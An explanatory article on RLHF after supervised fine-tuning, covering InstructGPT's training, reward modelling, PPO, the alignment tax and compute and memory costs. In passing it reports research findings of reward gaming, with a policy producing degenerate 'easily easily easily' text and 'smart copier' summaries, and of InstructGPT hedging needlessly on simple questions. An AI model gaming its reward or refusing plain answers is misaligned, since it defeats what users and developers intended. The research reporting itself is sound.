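# Reinforcement learning from human feedback after supervised fine-tuning: its compute cost, its reward problem and the cheaper alternatives

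## The stages of training and the case against a reinforcement learning stage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict text, then to imitate good answers to prompts. In the last stage, RLHF, the model writes its own answers and developers adjust it towards the ones people prefer. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and critics have asked ever since whether this last stage is worthwhile.

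### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given the ones before it. To produce text, the computer draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

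Pretraining, the first stage, runs through large amounts of text and, at each position, raises the probability the model gives to the token that came next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it continues text instead of answering it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the researcher Nathan Lambert's online textbook *The RLHF Book*, gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. That is a reasonable guess at how a web page containing the question would continue, but it is useless to someone who wants the answer.

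Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by showing the model prompts together with example answers, often ones that people wrote for the purpose. Call the prompt *x*, the example answer *y*, and its tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ in order, up to the last one, number *T*. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the example answer:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

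Here π is the probability the model assigns and θ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Suppose the example answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to reproduce the example word for word.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the pretraining loss on different data. The main change is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. They also use far less text and a lower learning rate, which makes each change to the parameters smaller. The open model OLMo 2 had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 10⁻⁵ in SFT. According to The RLHF Book, around a million prompts make a good foundation for later stages, and returns diminish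 quickly beyond that.

### What imitation leaves out

The SFT loss is computed from one answer per prompt, supplied by a person or another model. It doesn't use the answers that the model being trained would have written. Because probabilities must add up to one, making the example more likely makes the other answers less likely overall, but the loss doesn't distinguish those that were nearly as good from those that were terrible.

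Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) list three consequences of this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. First, important and unimportant errors count alike. If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.1 and "Thursday" 0.9 where the example answer has "Tuesday", and gives "big" 0.1 and "large" 0.9 where the example has "big", each mismatch adds 2.3 to the loss, though only the wrong day would mislead a reader. Second, the loss rewards the model for matching every example, including the poor ones. Third, the model predicts each token from human-written text during SFT but has to continue from its own text in use, so an early slip can lead it into text unlike anything in the examples. Ziegler and colleagues thought supervised training alone was not enough to correct this last kind of mistake.

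Better examples would help with some of this, and a developer can discard the bad ones. Other limits come from relying on demonstrations at all. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that systems which infer a goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, that good demonstrations are not always available, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the work by Stiennon and colleagues, adds that a model that predicts what a human would say may make up facts when it is unsure, which matters a good deal for chatbots.

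### Learning from comparisons

One of the Reddit posts in that account is by an athletic 28-year-old man who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders whether he is too old to start. He mentions in passing that he lives in San Jose. Suppose the prompt is this post with a request for a summary. In one candidate summary he asks whether 28 is too old to become a gymnast, and in another he asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". Both are fluent and about equally long, and they share most of their content. Anyone who has read the post can spot the mistake in the second faster than they could write a good summary themselves.

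RLHF uses such verdicts to train the language model, which is called the policy. Each answer that the policy produces for scoring is a rollout, and the reward is the score, a single number for the whole answer. There are far too many rollouts for people to score themselves. OpenAI's summarisation policy went through a million, while the dataset had 64,832 human comparisons. Developers therefore use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a higher number for answers that people would probably prefer. If it gave the first gymnastics summary 1.4 and the second 0.2 (invented figures), reinforcement learning would change the policy's parameters to make summaries like the first more probable and summaries like the second less so. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, SFT adjusts the model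 token by token towards a specific response, while RLHF works on whole responses and includes negative feedback, meaning examples of what to avoid.

A reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and its scores mean little outside that range. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. They measure the distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

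$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the policy writes an answer with probability 0.02 and the reference model writes it with probability 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers the policy writes, and it is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. Training subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward as a penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded cheerful text without this penalty, their policy produced strings similar to "easily easily easily".

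The reinforcement learning stage comes late because people can only compare answers if the model is already attempting the task. In the French example, two rollouts from the base model would be two lists of questions about capitals, and a preference between them would not show how to answer. The RLHF Book says that without some basic instruction-following, neither the collection of preferences nor the reinforcement learning can go ahead. The reference model also has to be good enough already, because training keeps the new model close to it.

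The order is a practical matter all the same, and Ziegler and colleagues tried both ways on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time; with SFT in between, the figure was 6%. (Their labellers, the people hired to judge the answers, nonetheless preferred the copier, which at least seldom got its facts wrong.)

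### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two 2011 papers on "preference-based" reinforcement learning, which replaced numerical rewards with judgements such as "this one is better than that one". Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with large neural networks. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. In their best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took a person less than an hour. Their policies started from random behaviour, with no imitation stage. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to match a style of writing well enough that people preferred the result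 to the original model 86% of the time, but 60,000 comparisons on summarisation produced the copying policies they called "smart copiers". A year later, Stiennon and colleagues added SFT before reinforcement learning, supervised their labellers much more closely and used larger models. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model about ten times its size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to instructions of every kind and called the result InstructGPT.

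### The argument for leaving the stage out

People began to doubt reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) almost as soon as it became famous. Lambert, who built an RLHF team at the time and thinks the doubters were wrong, recalls that many companies questioned whether they needed it, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. The 2023 paper *LIMA* argues that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, that alignment mostly teaches it which format to answer in, and that a fairly small set of examples should therefore be enough. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced the same year, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The combined case against the reinforcement learning stage is as follows.

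1. The stage costs far more than supervised fine-tuning.
2. It depends on a reward that nobody can specify reliably.
3. Simpler training on the same or similar data does about as well.
4. Developers should therefore use the simpler training.

RLHF's defenders concede that it takes more resources than SFT. Lambert calls it "far more costly" in compute, data and time, and Stiennon and colleagues reported about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for one day) for the reinforcement learning of their 6.7-billion-parameter model, on top of thousands of hours of labellers' work. But OpenAI compared the same 320 GPU-days with the cost of getting equally good summaries from a bigger model, and found RLHF cheaper. The balance between reinforcement learning and pretraining has also changed a great deal. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, says that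 reinforcement learning now on balance takes more compute than pretraining. Much of that compute goes into agents working on tasks in simulated environments, which is quite different from training on people's comparisons of summaries. Human labour can also cost more than computing. For one of the Atari games in the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues put the computing at about $25 and the human labour at about $36.

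The premise about rewards is also why researchers took up human feedback, because they could not write good rewards by hand for tasks such as summarising a text or performing a backflip. Critics reply that a learned reward moves the difficulty without removing it, since the reward model is a stand-in for the labellers' judgements, which are themselves a stand-in for what users want. How serious this is depends on the task. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary, yet two of the researchers agreed on which of two summaries was better only 73% of the time. They expected far more trouble where people disagree about what the model should do. Tasks with a verifiable reward, such as writing a program that must pass its tests or doing a sum with a known answer, need no model of anyone's preferences. The simpler methods also rely on human judgement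 for their example answers and comparisons, so a poor grasp of what people want counts against reinforcement learning in particular only if those methods suffer less from it.

"About as well" is the vaguest phrase in the argument, but "the same or similar data" is also ambiguous. It could mean the comparisons that would have trained a reward model, as in DPO, or it could mean spending the same budget on more and better example answers. The early experiments do not test the second possibility. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the SFT model they beat by a large margin was trained on summaries that Reddit users had already written.

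How the methods compare also depends on the measure. Ziegler and colleagues scored their summarisers with ROUGE, an automatic count of the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning alone scored lower than the SFT model on both of their datasets. But their labellers preferred it to the SFT model 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news articles. The same labellers also preferred it to the human-written summaries by similar margins, which the researchers took as a sign of a problem with the labelling. A developer might reasonably care about other things, such as accuracy, safety, or how the model copes with prompts unlike those in training, and two methods that tie on one of these can differ widely on another.

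The conclusion depends on some of its premises more than others. If simpler training matched reinforcement learning on everything a developer cared about, any extra cost would be reason enough to skip the reinforcement learning stage, and the argument would hardly need the premise about rewards. If it matches only on some things, the developer has to weigh the extra cost against the gain, and a large laboratory may well decide differently from the open research groups that, as Lambert notes, cannot afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. The premise about rewards can also count against the stage without the other two, because training towards a bad enough score could leave a model worse than it was after SFT, however little the stage cost.

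## How InstructGPT was trained

OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training GPT-3, a language model it published in 2020, on people's instructions. It trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Like other base models, GPT-3 often continued an instruction instead of carrying it out. When Ouyang and colleagues told it to use "serendipity" in a sentence, it wrote three wrong definitions and repeated the instruction after each. Given the same instruction, InstructGPT wrote about a woman who stumbles on the ideal job. Lambert describes InstructGPT's three training steps (supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model and reinforcement learning) as the widely accepted recipe when ChatGPT came out. Developers of leading models now use many more rounds of training.

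### Prompts and example answers

OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out its models on a web page called the Playground. Customers seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so the labellers had to write the first batch. OpenAI used those to train an early InstructGPT with SFT alone, released it for testing in early 2021 and collected the instructions that customers typed into it. The researchers removed personal details, took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and tested the final models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Of the prompts, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were general questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

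| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What the labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 12,725 SFT prompts contained fewer than 12,725 different instructions. Many of the labellers' prompts included worked examples, and the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by changing the examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on the labellers' own prompts.

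SFT made 16 passes through this data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, which is usually a reason to stop, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The researchers also chose the final SFT models by their reward model scores, so the baselines for reinforcement learning had already benefited a little from the comparisons.

### From rankings to a reward

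To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI asked a labeller to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties, which the researchers dropped.

To turn comparisons into scores, they relied on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of contests between pairs. Call the answer that the labeller preferred *y*ᵥᵥ (the winner) and the other one *y*ₗ (the loser), and let *r* be the score. The probability of that preference is then

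$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, φ, to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt with *K* ranked answers the loss is

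$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where the number under the fraction is the count of pairs. Suppose the reward model scores one answer a full point above another. If the labeller agreed, the pair contributes −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller preferred the other answer, it contributes 1.31, and training pushes the two scores harder in the opposite direction.

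The formula allows for inconsistent labellers because it predicts only how often people will choose an answer. But it assumes that every answer has a single score and that only the gap between scores affects the odds. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and real preferences may not fit that pattern. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers fit the reward model to comparisons but then use it to train a policy, so a reward model that predicts the comparisons well may still not produce the best policy.

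Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. The researchers set the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

The first attempt to train the reward model on the rankings failed. All the pairs were shuffled together, and because each answer appears in several pairs, the model saw the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass. Treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example solved this. It also took less computation, because for a prompt with nine answers, the model read each answer once instead of reading both answers in each of 36 pairs.

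OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter one could fit the data better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more compute during reinforcement learning. In tests, such reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. That is not far below the rate at which two labellers agree.

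### One round of reinforcement learning

The policy starts as a slightly different SFT model from the one described above. OpenAI trained it on the example answers for two passes instead of 16 and mixed in 10% pretraining text, because that helped the later training. A frozen copy serves as the reference model. The reinforcement learning algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

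In each round the policy writes one answer to each of 512 customer prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Training then subtracts the KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The coefficient β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, is the amount by which each unit of divergence reduces the reward. For example, an answer might have a score of 1.5 and a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −50 under the reference model. The log-probabilities differ by 10, so the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the penalised reward is 1.3.

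A difference of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write this answer as the reference model is. In an answer of 40 tokens, this is equivalent to making each token about 28% more likely. The penalty of 0.2 is also small. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 changes an even split to a preference of 55%. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model if the reward model's scores improve enough.

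The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also encourages the policy to explore and stops it from settling on one kind of answer. OpenAI tried a range of values for β, and people rated the answers poorly both with no penalty and with a β of 2. The best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

A reward of 1.3 might be high for a hard prompt and low for an easy one. PPO therefore uses a value model, also called a critic, to predict the reward. The advantage is the reward minus the prediction. If the value model predicted 0.9, the advantage is 0.4 and training makes the answer more likely. If it predicted 1.6, the advantage is −0.3 and training makes the answer less likely.

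In practice the value model makes a new prediction after every token, which helps to show where an answer went right or wrong. Write *V*ₜ for the prediction just before token *t*, and *R*ₜ for the reward at that token. Most tokens carry only their share of the KL penalty, and the reward model's score arrives with the last one. The surprise at each token, δₜ, and the advantage, *A*ₜ, are

$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

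In the earlier example, the summary wrongly connected the gymnast's question with living in San Jose. If the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when the summary reaches "San Jose", that token has a surprise of about −0.5, while the sensible words before it have surprises near zero. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly later surprises count towards a token's advantage. With λ at 1, the advantage is all the reward still to come minus the prediction. This estimate is accurate on average but noisy, and a lower λ relies more on the value model.

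OpenAI started the value model as a copy of the reward model and kept it separate from the policy. Stiennon and colleagues had done the same in their summarisation work, keeping the two separate so that the value model's updates wouldn't partly destroy the policy early in training. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* lists four models in a PPO run: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Some later algorithms save memory by omitting the value model.

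The last part of the round is the update. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρₜ between the token's probability under the policy as it now is and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. It then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range, and OpenAI set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising the probability above 0.12 brings no further gain. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.08 brings no further gain. The minimum in the formula removes these limits when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, so if a token has a positive advantage but its probability has fallen to 0.07, training still pushes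 the probability up at full strength.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The version without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, largely because training went very badly on one task. Clipping probably mattered less for InstructGPT. The robot policies were tiny networks trained on each batch of data several times, which gives a policy more chance to change too much. OpenAI split each batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and used each group once. The ratio is exactly 1 for the first group, since the policy has not changed yet, so clipping can affect only the other seven.

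Clipping discourages large changes from the policy's state at the start of each round. Hundreds of small updates could still move the policy far from the reference model, which the KL penalty discourages. The full run had about 500 rounds and 256,000 answers, roughly eight for each prompt.

### The alignment tax

Policies trained this way followed customers' instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on some public tests of reading comprehension, translation and common sense. The researchers call this loss an "alignment tax". The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with some worked examples in each prompt. PPO-ptx includes OpenAI's remedy and is the version normally called InstructGPT.

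| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that need reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, explains why this worried the company. If alignment makes a model worse at tasks people care about, they are less likely to use the aligned version. The remedy was to go on training the policy to predict GPT-3's original pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The full objective is

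$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z)\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward after the KL penalty, as defined earlier. The expression after γ is the ordinary pretraining objective, where *z* is a passage of pretraining text. Setting γ to zero gives plain PPO. OpenAI set it to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. The added text made little difference to labellers' preferences, but it recovered most of the losses the table shows for plain PPO.

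The researchers also tried to preserve old abilities by strengthening the KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 itself as the reference. Even at a β of 2, a hundred times the usual value, the reading scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that training measures the KL divergence only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. If few customers asked for French translations, that measurement barely reflects how the model would translate French, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

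Part of the tax came from SFT, before reinforcement learning began. On DROP without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, plain PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of the drop from GPT-3 to plain PPO was already present after SFT, and adding pretraining text did not undo it. The split between SFT and reinforcement learning is approximate because the SFT model tested here was trained for 16 passes over its data, while the policy started from a model trained for two.

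The measured tax therefore depends on which model is used as the reference. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages a model's scores over a set of general tests and subtracts the result from the reference model's average. If the reference model has already been through SFT, the difference leaves out any loss caused by SFT. That is the right figure for deciding whether to add a reinforcement learning stage, but someone choosing between the finished model and the original base model would want a figure that includes that loss.

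### What the labellers preferred

For the main evaluation, labellers judged the models' answers to prompts from customers who were not in the training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons (margins are 95% confidence intervals). GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, which puts examples of instructions and good answers before the customer's request, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

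The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. They also hired labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones.

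But a comparison with GPT-3 measures SFT and reinforcement learning together. The PPO models ranked first, followed by SFT, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4 ± 2% of the time, which is the most useful single figure for deciding whether to keep the reinforcement learning stage. This is a gap of about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The SFT model would still win about one comparison in four, so PPO clearly improved a model that was already fairly good.

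Some of that improvement may come from having more human judgements rather than from the algorithm. The SFT model learned from answers to about 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also learned from rankings of answers to another 33,000. The researchers did not report a comparison with an SFT model that had the same information or the same labelling budget.

More supervised data of the wrong kind would not have been enough. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Both models also did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on OpenAI's far smaller dataset. Public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and short-answer questions, but these made up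 only about 18% of customers' requests.

Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT improved on GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic scoring exaggerated the gains. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but the advantage disappeared without that request. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

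InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors that might matter. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour such answers too strongly. InstructGPT tended to accept false premises too. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

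### PPO was one choice among several

OpenAI did not use PPO for all the models it sold. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI says the InstructGPT models available to customers came from the same human feedback but a slightly different training method. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained a later model in the series, davinci-002, by SFT on people's example answers and on highly scored answers from its own models, and then used PPO with a reward model for its successor, davinci-003. Scale AI had supplied some of OpenAI's labellers and so had an interest in human feedback, but both methods depend on that feedback.

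Ouyang and colleagues suggested that algorithms other than PPO might get even better results from the same example answers and comparisons. One was expert iteration, in which a search or selection process finds better answers than the model usually gives and the model then learns to imitate them. Another was "simpler behavior cloning", which here means supervised training on a subset of the comparison data.

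## What the reinforcement learning stage costs in compute, memory and time

OpenAI reported that supervised fine-tuning of its 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60 with PPO-ptx, the version that mixes in pretraining text. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. One A100, a common GPU at the time, running continuously at peak speed, would need about 16 days for the supervised fine-tuning, 192 days for the reinforcement learning and 32 years for the pretraining.

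The reinforcement learning stage therefore used 12 times as much compute as SFT and 1.6% as much as pretraining. Critics who call it far more expensive than SFT are right, and so are Ouyang and colleagues, who call the cost of alignment "modest relative to pretraining". For a laboratory that pretrains its own models, another 1.6% is a small addition. A university group that downloads an open model pays only for fine-tuning, so a factor of 12 may determine what it can afford. These figures don't include the labellers' pay.

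A laboratory could have spent the money on a bigger model instead, but Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was more cost-effective, at least for their customers' requests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that GPT-3 would have needed more than 3,900 times its training compute to match InstructGPT's gain at following instructions. They don't have high confidence in any single estimate, and they found no gain on many standard language tests.

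### What the 60 petaflop/s-days paid for

OpenAI didn't break down the 60 petaflop/s-days, but it published enough of its settings for a rough estimate. A model does about 2 operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition. Training on the token takes about 6, because working out how to change the parameters takes about 4 more. Many studies, including *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. This works well for GPT-3, whose 3,640 petaflop/s-days corresponds to about 300 billion tokens, which is how many OpenAI used.

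The estimate also assumes that every sequence is 2,048 tokens long, the most GPT-3 can process at once. This is because computers handle examples in batches and often pad the short ones with blank tokens to make them all the same length.

| Part of the training (estimates) | Sequences | Operations per parameter per token | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: 12,725 prompts, 16 passes | 203,600 | 6 | 5.1 |
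| Pretraining text: 8 passages per answer | 2,048,000 | 6 | 51 |
| Reinforcement learning loop: 256,000 answers | 256,000 | 10 | 11 |

Of the 10 operations in the last row, 2 are for writing the answer, 2 for the reference model's pass over it and 6 for the update. The 11 petaflop/s-days include about 0.4 for the reward and value models combined, which have only 6 billion parameters each.

The estimate for SFT is close to the published 4.9, and the other two rows add up to 62, close to the published 60. Padding seems to be the right assumption for SFT, because the prompts and example answers together averaged only about 450 tokens, and at that length SFT would have taken 1.1 petaflop/s-days. The compute for the reinforcement learning loop is less certain. Customers' prompts averaged 166 tokens, and the labellers' own answers to such prompts averaged 88. If the policy's answers were of similar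 length and OpenAI avoided padding, the loop took about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. Without padding, it would stay under 2 for answers of up to about 200 tokens. With every sequence at its maximum length, the loop would have taken 11 petaflop/s-days, which is close to the upper limit.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to processing the pretraining text, which was included to protect GPT-3's other skills. Without that text, reinforcement learning would have used about twice as much compute as SFT, or only slightly more than SFT if neither used padding. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning inherently needs an order of magnitude more compute. But a developer who wants to avoid the alignment tax would still need the 60 petaflop/s-days.

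Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's fine-tuning used about 0.31% of GPT-3's training compute, well below the 1.6% from OpenAI's figures. The reinforcement learning loop alone comes to 0.30% in the estimate above, so Davidson and colleagues may have left out the pretraining text.

### Four models in memory

A GPU can only train a model that fits in its memory, however few operations the training takes. Training usually stores each parameter and its gradient (the direction in which to change it) as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. It also stores a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each change, at 4 bytes each. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen model, which is not being trained, needs only 2 bytes per parameter.

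SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 GB before it processes any text, which is more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. PPO with four models of this size trains two of them, the policy and the value model, which need 112 GB each. The reference model and the reward model are frozen and need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, or 2.25 times as much as SFT.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) say in *Efficient RLHF* that PPO needs over three times the memory of SFT. They trained Llama 7B, an open model from Meta, on eight A100s, but full PPO did not fit in memory. They instead measured its memory use on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and scaled up, which gave an estimate of 220 GB per GPU. Across eight GPUs, that is 1,760 GB, much more than the 252 GB figure.

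Their total also includes about 101 GB of activations, the intermediate results that a model has to keep until the update. The models themselves take up 112 GB per GPU, less than 252 GB because the eight GPUs split the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter between them, a technique from *ZeRO* (2019). Each GPU then holds 5.5 bytes per trained parameter instead of 16, so four 7-billion-parameter models should need 105 GB, close to the researchers' figure. *ZeRO* reports that splitting across 64 GPUs cut the memory for training one 7.5-billion-parameter model from 120 GB to 31.4 GB per GPU.

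OpenAI avoided most of the extra memory by keeping two of the models small. By the same arithmetic, SFT of the 175-billion-parameter model needed about 2,800 GB. Reinforcement learning added 350 GB for the reference model, 96 GB for the 6-billion-parameter value model and 12 GB for the reward model, an increase of 16%. If all four models had had 175 billion parameters, they would have needed 6,300 GB.

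Santacroce and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. This reduced PPO's memory use to 68 GB per GPU. Switching off the policy's added matrices gives the reference model, so there is no need to store both. Their final version, Hydra-PPO, uses a single frozen model for all four roles, with one set of added matrices for the policy and another for the value model. The models then took up 16 GB instead of 53 GB. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra-PPO won slightly more often on average than ordinary PPO with LoRA on Llama 7B, but less often on a smaller model.

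### Writing is slower than reading

During SFT, the GPU can process all the tokens of an example answer at once because the whole answer is already available. The policy has to generate its own answers in reinforcement learning, one token at a time. For each token, the GPU reads all the model's parameters from its memory, along with stored results for the earlier tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the speed of these reads as the main limit on generation.

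A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, all of which the GPU must read to generate each token. An A100 can fetch about 2,000 GB a second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens at least 7 seconds. The arithmetic for those 1,000 tokens would take the same GPU less than a twentieth of a second, so it spends nearly all its time fetching data.

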